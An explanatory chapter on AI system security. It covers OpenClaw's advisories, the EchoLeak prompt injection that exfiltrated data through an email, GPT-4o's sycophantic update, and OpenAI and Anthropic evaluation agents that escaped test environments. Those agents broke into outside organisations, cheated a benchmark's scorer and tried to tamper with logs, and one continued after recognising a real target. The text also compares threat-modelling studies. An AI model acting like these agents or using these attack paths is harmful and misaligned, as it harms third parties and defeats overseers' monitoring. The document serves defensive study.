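The most misunderstood limit of signatures is that they show where a component came from but not how it behaves. If the publisher of a backdoored adapter signs it, the signature is valid. The signature is also valid if an attacker breaks into an honest publisher's build system and inserts malicious code before signing. Cesarano and Monperrus report that this happened in 2026 to LiteLLM, a widely used program for relaying model requests.

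An independent team can sometimes rebuild ordinary software from its source code and check that the result is identical, which would reveal code inserted during the build. This check doesn't work for a trained model, because even two honest training runs with the same data and settings produce slightly different weights. Cesarano and Monperrus suggest using it for the repeatable steps, such as preparing the data and converting the file, so that only the training itself depends on trusting the people and machines that ran it.

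Regression tests examine behaviour, but the number of tests limits what they can show. If a new adapter handles n independent cases without a mistake, its true error rate could be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 300 correct refunds, the error rate could be as high as 1%, which would mean about 100 mistakes a month for a shop that handles 10,000 refunds a month. The calculation assumes that the test cases resemble the real ones, which isn't true when an attacker is looking for an unusual case.

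### Keeping a tested system together

These measures work better when they cover the whole system. Cesarano and Monperrus propose the equivalent of a lockfile, the list software projects use to fix the exact version of every part. The shop's list would name the base model, the refund adapter, the system prompt, the document index and its search model, the tool descriptions, the router's threshold, and the evaluator and its passing score. The shop would run its tests on that combination. To enforce the list, code would block the assistant from starting with any other combination.

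The list also helps when something goes wrong. Suppose the shop changes its index, prompt and evaluator within the same two weeks, and the replies get worse. There are eight combinations of old and new parts (2 × 2 × 2), and the staff may have to test several to find the cause. If the log records which versions produced each reply, they can see when the trouble began and which part had just changed. Changing one part at a time is slower but makes the cause much quicker to find.

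Rollback also needs preparation. OpenAI was able to withdraw its April 2025 update to GPT-4o because it still had the earlier version. The shop can do the same with its adapter if it has also kept the matching prompt and index. Rolling back won't recover money that a faulty adapter refunded or delete the notes it wrote to memory. To limit this damage, the shop could release a new adapter to a small share of customers first and record the adapter's version on each note, so that staff can find and delete any that a faulty version wrote.

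The shop can't roll back to a model that its provider no longer offers. It could keep an open model on its own servers as a backup and test it on the same refund cases. It would be cheaper to send all refunds to employees until a replacement model passes those tests.

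## Vulnerabilities and incidents in deployed systems

An experiment tests only the attacks and components that its designers choose. Other records come from deployed systems, where people who find a flaw can publish a security advisory describing it and usually its fix, and companies sometimes publish reports after something goes wrong.

### 470 advisories about one agent framework

OpenClaw, the personal agent that Van hamme and colleagues used for their attack tree, appears to have the largest set of advisories sorted by component. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) classified all 470 advisories from 31 January to 15 April 2026 and compared the full set with an earlier snapshot from February.

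| Part of OpenClaw | What it does | February | 15 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Authenticates connections and passes messages between the other parts | 40 | 121 |
| Message channels | Connect the agent to Telegram, Slack and other platforms | 35 | 119 |
| Command policy | Decides which shell commands may run on the user's computer | 46 | 77 |
| Tool dispatch | Turns the model's tool calls into actions | 40 | 69 |
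| Container boundary | Confines the agent's tools | 17 | 39 |
| Plugins and skills | Add abilities written by other people | 7 | 28 |
| Model context | Holds everything the model reads | 5 | 11 |
| Host computer, model provider, links between agents | | 0 | 6 |
| **Total** | | **190** | **470** |

The gateway and the message channels account for just over half of the advisories. Both are ordinary software that has to check who is connecting, so most of these flaws would have existed even if the agent's model had resisted every prompt injection.

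Only 11 advisories concern the text that reaches the model. This doesn't mean prompt injection is a small problem, because an advisory normally describes a fault that developers can repair, and they can't repair a model's tendency to follow planted text the way they can repair a login check.

### A path, a false assumption and a malicious skill

Three of the flaws, each rated moderate or high on its own, formed a complete path from a tool call by the model to running commands on the user's computer. One involved where a tool could direct a connection, another the credential sent with that connection, and the third who could change the list of approved commands. An attacker who could influence the model's tool calls would not have needed to log in. Suwansathit and colleagues worked this out by comparing the code before and after the fixes, not from a recorded attack. A team that ranked its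 repairs by the individual ratings could have left the path open too long. Similarly, a reviewer who rated each crossing in Trail of Bits' browser map alone would underestimate its severity.

The command policy had a more basic problem. It compares each command with a list of what the user has approved, and its designers assumed that code could tell what a command would do from its text. But the shell, which runs the command, has its own rules for interpreting text, so the checker and the shell could interpret the same line differently. In February, developers fixed three bugs of this kind in three days, treating each as a separate problem.

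One suggestion is to run approved commands without the shell, so that code passes the program's name and its inputs separately. Parameterised queries solved SQL injection in a similar way.

A malicious skill on OpenClaw's public registry, offered as a tool for financial data, avoided the command policy because it relied on users to install malware by hand. Its instructions presented the malware as a program that the user had to install first, and the agent passed this on. The policy checks only commands that the agent runs, so it did not cover the manual installation.

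OpenClaw loaded the skill's text into the model's context and gave it the same authority as the owner's instructions. Suwansathit and colleagues recommend reviewing skills before publication, signing them, and labelling their text so that the model can distinguish it from the owner's. As with a backdoored adapter, a valid signature alone wouldn't have stopped this skill. A reviewer might have caught it, although the publisher had kept the harmful code elsewhere so that a scanner wouldn't flag the skill.

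### Trust decided one call at a time

According to Suwansathit and colleagues, these flaws all arose because OpenClaw's developers decided whom to trust separately at each call site (a place in the code where one part invokes another), with no rule covering the whole system. Each decision made sense if the other parts behaved well.

The pattern is clearest in the message channels. OpenClaw had connectors for 15 platforms, each with its own code for checking senders. In 13 of the 35 messaging advisories in the February snapshot, the connector recognised an approved sender by a name that people can change instead of the permanent identifier that the platform assigns.

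OpenClaw's tests didn't catch this flaw because they checked whether the feature worked. One test confirmed that the Telegram connector accepted messages from approved usernames. A regression test like this can preserve a flaw if its author thought the flaw was a feature. The developers fixed the flaw by removing the feature, and they reversed the test to confirm that the connector blocks those messages.

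The researchers argue that a single shared function for identifying senders would have prevented all 13 flaws. A mistake in that function would have affected every platform, but the developers would have had only one place to inspect and repair.

Another flaw is a real case of the laundering between agents that Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated. When one OpenClaw session sent a message to another, the software stored it as though the user had typed it. The fix records whether each message came from an outside user, another session or the system itself. Code now excludes messages from other sessions when it saves material to memory, which is an enforced control. The model also receives a short note that the message came from another session, but it could ignore the note.

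OpenClaw left the container's isolation to the default settings of Docker, the program that runs the container, and passed along any settings that weakened that isolation. Developers fixed this by adding 691 lines of code and removing 6, which suggests there had been little checking before. In their risk scores for OpenClaw, Van hamme and colleagues counted the container as blocking one way out, which depends on checks like these.

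Suwansathit and colleagues propose a single policy boundary where code can inspect the whole request, including who or what started it, the command and its parameters. This is close to Anderson's reference monitor. The boundary would probably have stopped the path made of three flaws, since no existing check covered all of it. But nobody has tested how many of the 470 flaws it would have prevented. The gateway also illustrates the danger of concentrating trust, because an attacker who controls it can reach everything connected to it. The central check would have to be small enough for people to examine thoroughly, which was Anderson's third requirement.

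### Why advisory counts are not risk rates

A risk rate is the number of harmful events divided by the number of opportunities for them. Advisory counts include neither number, because they don't record how many people ran the faulty version, how often anyone attacked it, or whether any attack succeeded.

Advisory counts depend heavily on how hard people look for flaws. OpenClaw gained more than 100,000 stars on GitHub within weeks of becoming popular, and its first 73 advisories came from a coordinated audit. A closed product with worse flaws might have no public advisories because outsiders can't read its code. Attention also moves between components. The command policy's share of the advisories fell from 24.2% in February to 16.4% in April, while its count rose from 46 to 77. The share fell because people had found more flaws in other components, not because the policy had become safer.

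Counts also depend on how people file their findings. One mistake about sender names produced 13 advisories, and a single advisory can cover several fixes. Suwansathit and colleagues describe the path to the user's computer as three advisories, but they list only two in their references, one of which covers two code changes.

A count of zero is no more reliable. Three of the categories had no advisories in February and had six between them by mid-April.

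The gateway had about three times as many advisories as the container, but a typical one was about equally serious. Of the gateway's 121 advisories, 54 (45%) were rated critical or high, compared with 16 of the container's 39 (41%). A team building a similar system could use the distribution of advisories to decide where to look for vulnerabilities, starting with the code that identifies senders and connections. The counts don't show that its container needs only a third as much attention as its gateway.

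### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their emails and files. Researchers at Aim Security found it in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the case from public information.

The attacker only had to send an employee an email. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, the system could retrieve the email and place its untrusted text in the model's context along with confidential files. Instructions in the email led the model to put private data in its answer, and the program that displayed the answer automatically sent the data to the attacker.

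Microsoft had a model-based control, a classifier that looked for planted instructions in incoming text. It also had two enforced controls: a filter that removed outside links from answers and a browser rule that limited which sites the display could contact. Neither enforced control covered every case, so a reviewer has to check what such a control covers as well as where it runs.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, about a month before the public disclosure, so customers had nothing to install. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips some links and images from outside messages, and that Microsoft reportedly added options to keep such messages away from Copilot in some situations. These options protect internal files, but employees may get worse answers to questions about customers when they are in use.

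The two researchers call EchoLeak the first known use of prompt injection to take data from a system in live use. Security researchers carried out the attack, and Microsoft found no evidence that anyone else had, so EchoLeak is better understood as a demonstration of how data could be taken than as a theft.

Reddy and Gujral also include a table of which defences would stop which step. At one point they describe its ticks as test results, but they call the table theoretical in its caption and state elsewhere that they ran no experiments. They also argue that the attack would fail by design if Copilot never used emails from unknown senders to answer questions about internal projects, yet in the table they mark a similar measure as failing against the automatic leak. The written argument is more convincing, because the model can't follow instructions in an email that never enters its context.

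### An update that passed its tests

The GPT-4o incident of April 2025 began when a new version of the model crossed the boundary from training into ChatGPT, with no attacker involved. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

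The control was OpenAI's release process, which included automated tests, hands-on testing by experts, safety evaluations, and an A/B test comparing a small group of users' reactions to the new version with reactions to the old one. The automated tests generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the model, but some of the expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and the safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. The company gave the good test figures more weight than the testers' vague impression and released the new version.

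OpenAI's update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the A/B test used such ratings too. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so a model that had learned to please them could do well in the test because of the behaviour that made it harmful. This is an inference from OpenAI's description of its process, and OpenAI presents its own account of the causes as an early assessment. The kettle shop has a similar weakness, because its evaluator both selects training data and approves the adapter trained on it.

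OpenAI also believes that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have caused the problem together. It had tested the combined model before release, a step that the makers of Ding's colluding adapters would want users to skip. The test missed the problem because it didn't measure the right behaviour.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April. By Sunday, staff could see that something was wrong, and they changed the system prompt that night as a stopgap. On Monday they began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

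OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking a launch over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when the only evidence is its testers' judgement. An analyst using STPA would approve of this change because it gives the testers' feedback a defined effect on the launch decision. OpenAI published the commitment on 2 May, a few days after the rollback, so it does not show how the company has acted since.

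### Agents that left their test environment

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. It ran them without some of the safeguards in its public products so that the results would reflect their full ability. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents being tested reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face while looking for solutions to the benchmark. They ran commands on 41 worker processes in Hugging Face's live service, obtained credentials, and downloaded four private code repositories.

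Requests from OpenAI's agents reached the internet, and messages passed between agents that were supposed to be working separately. OpenAI had assumed isolation would prevent both, since each agent worked in a sandbox, a sealed environment with no direct internet connection. The requests and messages went through a shared internal service that supplied the agents' software packages. OpenAI had included this service as a safer alternative to direct internet access, but it could reach the internet and many agents could write to it, so it was part of the isolation boundary.

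OpenAI had several chances to notice.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet through the shared service | An internal team saw some of this activity at around that time |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research network | On-call staff linked it to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The service crashed, and staff found that agents had gained administrator control of it | Staff rebuilt it, fixed the known weaknesses, and resumed testing on 7 July |
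| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again through the rebuilt service | None until after the break-in |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July |
| 19–20 July | An alert about other activity led staff to the connection | OpenAI stopped the evaluations and informed Hugging Face |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that some of them could have led to an earlier response. In STPA's terms, feedback had reached the controllers, but they misunderstood the situation. The people running incident response didn't realise in early July that the agents were communicating or why that mattered.

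In July, staff fixed the weaknesses they knew about but did not close the path to the outside. Agents could still use a service that could reach it, and they found another way through that service within about a day of testing.

The open path also affected training, and closing such a path doesn't undo what a model has already learned. The model mainly responsible had trained while agents could use the message board and reach the internet. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the surrounding infrastructure became more common during one of the training runs behind this model, and that some of them had earned rewards.

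The benchmark itself contributed to the problem. No model had solved 198 of its 898 tasks (22%), and some of these may be impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Removing impossible tasks would therefore be a useful control, although it would not appear on a network diagram.

OpenAI removed the shared service from this environment and now requires risky code to run in a more strongly isolated sandbox. It has added network controls to the surrounding infrastructure that are independent of those around each sandbox. It is also extending its monitoring of the models' written reasoning. After a serious alert, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June the default had been to let the evaluation continue. Some measures, such as a company-wide tool for stopping evaluations,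 were still in development when OpenAI published the report in August.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it. The company also says the instructions and software around its public products can make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. OpenAI ran these checks after it knew what to look for, and it calls the experiments on public safeguards preliminary.

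OpenAI invited the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour, and Greenblatt (2026) summarises their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the message board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours, agents had developed a way to cheat on any ExploitGym task. They then worked for days on getting the scorer to accept the cheats and tried to tamper with logs. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors use.

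The three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, according to a METR post that beSpacific (2026) reposted. They stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. The public account of the warnings in May and June therefore comes mainly from OpenAI.

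### A test environment that was never sealed

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which a model could have obtained internet access. In six of them, a Claude model reached the internet and broke into a real organisation's live systems. The earliest cases dated from April.

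The models' commands reached the outside world from a test environment that Anthropic believed had no internet connection. The environment belonged to Anthropic's evaluation partner, Irregular, and because of a misunderstanding between the companies it was connected, so the assumed control did not exist. The prompt made things worse by stating that the models had no internet access. At least at first, the models treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise.

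| Model | What it did | When signs appeared that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Took credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data | Recognised that the system was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems | Considered the possibility, then wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation |
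| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Anthropic notes that only its newest model stopped without prompting. That model had already broken in when it stopped. Anthropic also warns against concluding much from the three cases, which were not designed as a comparison.

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which the models would have had the wrong aims. Others have disputed this. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi relays the critic Nathan Calvin's complaint that Anthropic gave Congress a similar explanation in a letter and later walked it back. The misconfiguration explains how the models reached real systems, but not why Opus 4.7 continued in all four runs after recognising where it was. In two of those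 runs, the model reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Whichever explanation is right, a network block outside the model would have prevented all six break-ins.

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on the day the review began. It plans to monitor evaluation transcripts more closely, improve its tools for investigating them, and check its vendors' environments more rigorously. The most important check is a simple test, before the first run, of whether a machine in the environment can reach the internet. Each company could have run this test, and a review of only one company's systems might not have made clear who was responsible for it.

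When Anthropic disclosed the incidents, it was in talks with METR about an independent review with access to all the transcripts. METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic covers the company's use of AI in its own research. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes that report as separate from METR's investigation into the hacking incidents.

### What case reports can establish

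A single well-documented case is enough to show that a failure path exists. The OpenAI case showed that agents in the company's test environment could reach the internet. The evidence for it is unusually good because two companies with different interests held matching records. The credentials that OpenAI found among the agents' files included some that Hugging Face had already replaced after detecting an intruder. For the GPT-4o update and the runs at Anthropic, the public evidence is mostly each company's own account.

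Case reports are much weaker evidence of how common a failure is. Of the four cases, only Anthropic's comes with a total:

6 ÷ 141,006 = 0.004%, or about one run in 23,500

Anthropic doesn't say how many of the runs had a live connection, so this rate isn't the chance that a model with one will attack somebody. If only 600 runs had one, the rate among those would be 1%. The review could also have missed some cases.

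METR (2026) reported in August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders. Such a result should be reported with the number of runs, because even after 1,000 independent runs without an incident, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, about 70 times the figure from Anthropic's review.

Case reports also don't show how often controls worked, because companies rarely report failed attacks. If a filter stops 99 attacks out of 100 and only the remaining one is written up, a reader who relied on the reports would think that the filter always fails. The 2026 reports do mention a few successes, but only because another control had failed. Hugging Face's permissions blocked one agent's attempts to reach more of the company's systems, and the registry that hosted Mythos 5's malicious package removed it automatically after about an hour.

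Some failures also go unrecorded. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the time of its post hadn't noticed the intrusions, which might never have been discovered without the review.

It is also hard to tell from an incident which repair mattered. OpenAI and Anthropic each changed several things at once, so if neither has another incident of this kind, the reason could be any one of the changes, all of them together, or luck.

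According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigation. That would help find the causes, but calculating an incident rate also requires counting the runs without incidents. The kettle shop could start by logging every refund request at its payment connector and the reason for each rejection. Staff would then know how often the limit had blocked a request. To estimate how many bad refunds still got through, they would also have to check a random sample of the approved ones by hand.

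## How much architecture reviews find

An architecture review can miss flaws. Van hamme and colleagues' attack tree for OpenClaw, for example, seems to lack a path through the browser. Researchers have measured how much reviewers miss by giving several teams the same design and comparing the results, usually against an answer key. Most of the people tested were students, and few of the systems contained any AI.

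### Precision and coverage

Precision is the share of reported flaws that are real. Coverage, which many of the studies call recall, is the share of real flaws that the review finds. Suppose the kettle shop's design has 20 flaws, and a reviewer reports 10 problems, of which 8 are real:

precision = 8 ÷ 10 = 80%

coverage = 8 ÷ 20 = 40%

The shop can work out the precision by investigating all 10 reported flaws, but it can't work out the coverage, because nobody there knows that there are 20 flaws. After staff fix the 8 real flaws the reviewer found, 12 remain, but the reviewer's report would look the same if there were no flaws left.

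Researchers therefore need an answer key, which is often an expert's list, but experts miss flaws too. Suppose an expert lists only 10 of the shop's 20 flaws, including 6 of the 8 that the reviewer found. Measured against that list, the reviewer's coverage is 60% instead of the true 40%. Precision is 60% instead of 80%, because the two real flaws missing from the list count as false alarms.

### Students with a checklist

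Microsoft used STRIDE, its set of six prompts for finding threats, for years without publishing figures on how well it worked. Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen (2015) tried to measure this in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*. Over three years, 57 final-year master's students in computer science used STRIDE to analyse a system for publishing newspapers online. They worked in teams of about four and had reportedly received more training than most Microsoft practitioners.

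| | First two years | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | 10 | 4 |
| Correct threats found per hour | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Precision | 81% | 76% |
| Coverage | 36% | 31% |

The hourly rate of 1.8 includes only the time spent finding threats. Writing them up took about as long, so the rate for both tasks together was 0.9. In the third year, the students first added login and access controls to the system, and their diagrams were more than three times as large.

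Teams varied widely around these averages. One team found 53 of the 55 threats on its answer key and raised 15 false alarms, while another found 8 of 60 and raised 7 false alarms. Teams that spent longer did not reliably find more. The students rated STRIDE as easy or moderately difficult, and most seemed unaware of how much they had missed.

Scandariato and colleagues checked the students' work against Microsoft's own catalogue of threats. They counted a threat as overlooked if it was in the catalogue and applied to the system, but the team had given no example of it. The students had the catalogue in front of them but still missed about two thirds of the threats that applied. The researchers suspect that the number of entries overwhelmed the students.

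The 36% also reflects only threats in the catalogue, because the catalogue served as the answer key. A threat outside it could not count as overlooked, and a team that reported one would have been marked as raising a false alarm. The study therefore measures how thoroughly people work through a checklist but not how much the checklist omits, which may matter more for an AI system.

STRIDE seemed to improve what the third-year teams wrote afterwards. Before the analysis, they assumed that users would log in somehow. After it, they asked for hard-to-guess passwords, encrypted login details and sessions that expire. There was no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking about the same system a second time.

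### One component at a time, or two

A reviewer can apply STRIDE to each component separately or to each interaction (a pair of components and the flow between them). Tuma and Scandariato (2018), in *Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared*, randomly assigned 110 master's students, in 27 teams, to one method or the other and had them analyse a home monitoring system. Teams that checked components found 62% of the threats, and teams that checked interactions found 49%. Precision was 60% for both. Schneider's complaint about reviewing components in isolation suggests the opposite, that checking interactions should work better.

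The instructions for checking interactions were more complicated, which may explain the lower coverage. The result also doesn't settle Schneider's point, because each interaction is a single link, while attacks like EchoLeak pass through several. The 62% coverage isn't directly comparable with the 36% from 2015, because the studies used different systems, versions of STRIDE and answer keys.

The students who checked components also found more correct threats per hour, 4.35 against 3.27, though that difference could be due to chance. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) repeated the comparison with 45 students and found the reverse, with 3.57 correct threats per hour for teams that checked interactions and 2.5 for teams that checked components. This difference could also be due to chance, but the researchers couldn't show that the two methods were equally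 fast either. A team can reasonably pick whichever it finds easier to follow.

### Whether the diagram helps

In the 2018 experiment, the students were more likely to be right about threats to data flows that crossed a trust boundary. This supports starting a review at the boundaries, as Trail of Bits does. But the students may have done better there because the teams concentrated on the edges of the system, where the threats they knew best, such as SQL injection, tend to occur. The students were also unsure where to draw the boundaries, and a boundary in the wrong place would direct attention to the wrong flows.

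None of this separates the value of the drawing from the value of thinking about the system for several hours. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models for security threat validation* (2024) describes a planned experiment that would help. Participants judge which threats on a list are real. Those who get a diagram all get the same one, so skill at drawing doesn't affect the result. The experiment also tests whether advice from a language model helps. The paper is a registered report, meaning the researchers publish their method before they have results, so they can't change it to suit what they find.

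Judging threats is a different skill from finding them, so it should be tested in its own experiment. An engineer checking a language model's suggestions mostly needs to tell real threats from false ones.

### Professionals at two automotive companies

Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, studied 15 people at two automotive companies. The first was a large maker of trucks and buses whose staff analysed threats every day. The second was a younger company that tests software for self-driving vehicles. Its staff knew their product well but had little security experience.

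Each company formed two teams to analyse one of its own systems. One team used STRIDE and ranked the threats at the end. The other used eSTRIDE, which starts by marking the most important assets and then follows them through the diagram.

| | First company: STRIDE | First company: eSTRIDE | Second company: STRIDE | Second company: eSTRIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct threats | 12 | 13 | 40 | 32 |
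| High-priority threats among them | 4 | 8 | 6 | 15 |
| False alarms | 15 | 0 | 12 | 14 |
| Correct threats per hour | 3.0 | 2.6 | 5.7 | 5.6 |

The two methods were about equally fast, but the eSTRIDE teams found at least twice as many high-priority threats. That is a good reason to start with the refund and the email at the kettle shop rather than the first box on the diagram. The evidence is limited, though, because only one team used each method at each company. Some of the researchers had also invented eSTRIDE, and Tuma decided which threats were correct, asking the companies' experts about unclear cases. Of the 15 false alarms at the first company, 13 were threats the team had described too briefly to assess.

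Experience seems to have helped people judge how serious a threat was. At the first company, the STRIDE team's priorities matched the researchers' in 73% of cases. At the second, they matched in only 32%, and the team had rated half of its threats too high. Risk scores in methods such as MATRA depend on ratings of this kind, so a score from a team of beginners may reflect their inexperience more than the system's actual risk.

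### Estimating what both teams missed

Neither company had a definitive list of threats to check against, so Tuma and colleagues could not measure coverage. But comparing the paired teams shows that each missed many threats. The two teams at the first company had 6 threats in common, and those at the second had 14. The second company's teams together found 17 high-priority threats, 11 of which its STRIDE team had missed.

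The overlap also allows a rough estimate of how many threats neither team found. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking the fish from one catch and seeing how many turn up in the next.

estimated total = one team's threats × the other team's threats ÷ threats that both found

First company: 12 × 13 ÷ 6 = 26

Second company: 40 × 32 ÷ 14 ≈ 91

If these totals are right, each team found between 35% and 50% of the threats in its system. This estimate, which isn't in the paper, assumes that every threat is equally easy to find and that the teams searched independently. Obvious threats turn up in both lists, which makes the estimated total too low and the estimated coverage too high. The teams also looked at different parts of the system because they used different methods, which reduces the overlap and has the opposite effect.

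The kettle shop could do this with little effort by having two people review the design separately and then compare their lists of flaws. A large overlap would be mildly reassuring, though both reviewers could still miss the same flaws because they lack the same knowledge. If the lists barely overlap, there are probably many more flaws to find.

### Two applications with known flaws

Security trainers publish deliberately vulnerable applications for students to practise on, and a review's findings can be checked against the known flaws in these applications. Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) used two of them in *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*. AzureGoat is a web application on Microsoft's cloud with 7 known flaws. VulnBank is a banking application with 63, including 10 in an AI customer support feature much like the kettle shop's.

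The researchers compared two programs that list threats to a system based on its design. Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool applies fixed rules to a data flow diagram. ThreMoLIA, which the researchers built, gives the diagram to GPT-5 along with several catalogues of threats, some specific to AI. Neither program received the list of known flaws. An expert counted a flaw as covered if at least one listed threat described it or the condition that made it exploitable.

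| | AzureGoat | VulnBank | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's tool | 4 of 7 | 35 of 63 | 39 of 70 (56%) |
| ThreMoLIA with the least information | 7 of 7 | 46 of 63 | 53 of 70 (76%) |
| ThreMoLIA at its best | 7 of 7 | 58 of 63 | 65 of 70 (93%) |

Microsoft's tool missed all 10 flaws in the AI support feature, and ThreMoLIA at its best found all 10. A program that works from fixed rules can't report a kind of threat its rules don't cover. But missing AI rules explain only part of the gap, because ThreMoLIA also did better on the other 60 flaws, covering 55 (92%) compared with 39 (65%) for Microsoft's tool.

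The 93% figure overstates ThreMoLIA's performance because, for VulnBank, it combines the results of two set-ups that had extra project documents. Separately, these set-ups covered 54 and 52 flaws. Microsoft's tool worked from the diagram and its description, so it is fairer to compare its 56% with ThreMoLIA's 76%. The language model still has a clear lead in that comparison, although the researchers combined the results of three ThreMoLIA runs and ran Microsoft's tool once.

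Adamov and colleagues didn't count false alarms. A language model checked ThreMoLIA's output and removed threats it classified as invented. The researchers treated the remaining extra threats as valid, reasoning that a system can have any number of valid threats. That view is defensible, but it means a program could reach 100% by listing every conceivable threat, which would leave an engineer to read the whole list. The result also depends on the expert's judgement, because the expert could count a vague threat such as "an attacker abuses the login" as covering several flaws.

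GPT-5 may also have seen both applications in its training data, since they are public. The researchers renamed them to reduce this risk, but a model might still recognise a familiar design. Two practice applications are also a small sample. Their flaws were put there for students to find, so they are probably easier to spot than the path through three separate flaws in OpenClaw, or the service that OpenAI staff had added as a safety measure.

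### Sorting threats is a different task

Other studies make language models look worse at threat modelling. *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2025) tested five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on six known threats to 5G phone networks. The models had to decide which of the six STRIDE categories applied to each threat, for a total of 36 yes-or-no decisions. The best model was right 72% of the time on average. The answer key contains 14 yeses and 22 noes, so a program that always answered no would have scored 61%.

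Some of the models' errors are debatable. In one threat, an attacker impersonates part of the network. Every model called this spoofing. AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy marked that wrong because their answer key classifies the threat only by its effect on the user, whose private information leaks. They acknowledge that their key may not be the only correct one.

More worryingly, the models' answers often left out what a threat could lead to. They listed disclosure of information as a result of eavesdropping but rarely added that an attacker could use this information to impersonate someone or alter data. A reviewer who made this mistake at the kettle shop would record a leaked payment key as a loss of privacy and miss that an attacker could use it to issue refunds.

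In *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026) gave the same task to eight small open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. With one fixed answer per question, the best set-up found 11 of the 14 correct labels and added 7 wrong ones. Extra training on telecommunications or security texts didn't consistently help. Models of this size are much weaker than those companies now use for such work, so these results reveal little about what current systems can do.

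These results don't contradict ThreMoLIA's, because finding a threat and sorting it are separate tasks. If a tool identifies that the courier's delivery note can carry instructions to the shop's model, it matters little whether the tool labels this spoofing or tampering. A tool could also sort every threat it was given correctly and still miss this one.

Two other studies look more directly at finding threats. *Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs* (2025) tested three models on 24 system descriptions with 745 known threats. The models found plausible threats, including some missing from the answer key, but their analysis was shallower and less reliable than an expert's. Van Landuyt and colleagues (2026) compared several AI tools with threat lists from experts and novices. Adamov and colleagues cite this benchmark for its finding that no prompting method was best in every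 case. That fits their own experience with VulnBank, where adding documents once lowered the score.

I think a language model is already worth using as a second reviewer, because it costs little and can draw on threat lists that a busy engineer would skip. The evidence doesn't support using one as the only reviewer.

### Reviewing the review tool

An AI tool that reviews designs is itself a multi-component system that takes in text and produces decisions. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) therefore applied STPA, which traces who controls what, to a tool that performs STPA. The controllers were the language model, the programs that check its output, the part that compares several models' answers, the gate that releases the report, and the engineer on call.

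The analysis found hazards that a review of the target system alone would miss. For example, the review tool might email a report that still contains errors, or attribute results to the wrong version of a model. Someone might also tamper with the system description to influence the tool's analysis. At the kettle shop, a supplier could insert instructions in its documentation for the review tool to leave the supplier's connector out of the list of risks.

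The researchers turned these hazards into rules and linked each rule to the code that applies it. The tool enforces some of these controls. It creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, command and way of being unsafe, so the model can't skip one without giving a reason. The tool also won't produce a PDF or send an email while its checks report errors, unless an engineer records a justification. But the slots cover only the controllers and commands that the model has already listed. The checks look for problems such as vague wording and missing links between entries, so a precise, well-linked hazard could pass even if it were entirely wrong.

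In one test, two strong models ran the tool on its own design and recovered 18 of its 21 rules for writing an analysis and all 8 of its rules for managing the process. A weaker pair recovered 12 of the writing rules and 3 of the process rules. This suggests the choice of model matters a great deal. The test doesn't show that the 29 rules are sufficient, because the answer key was the researchers' own list.

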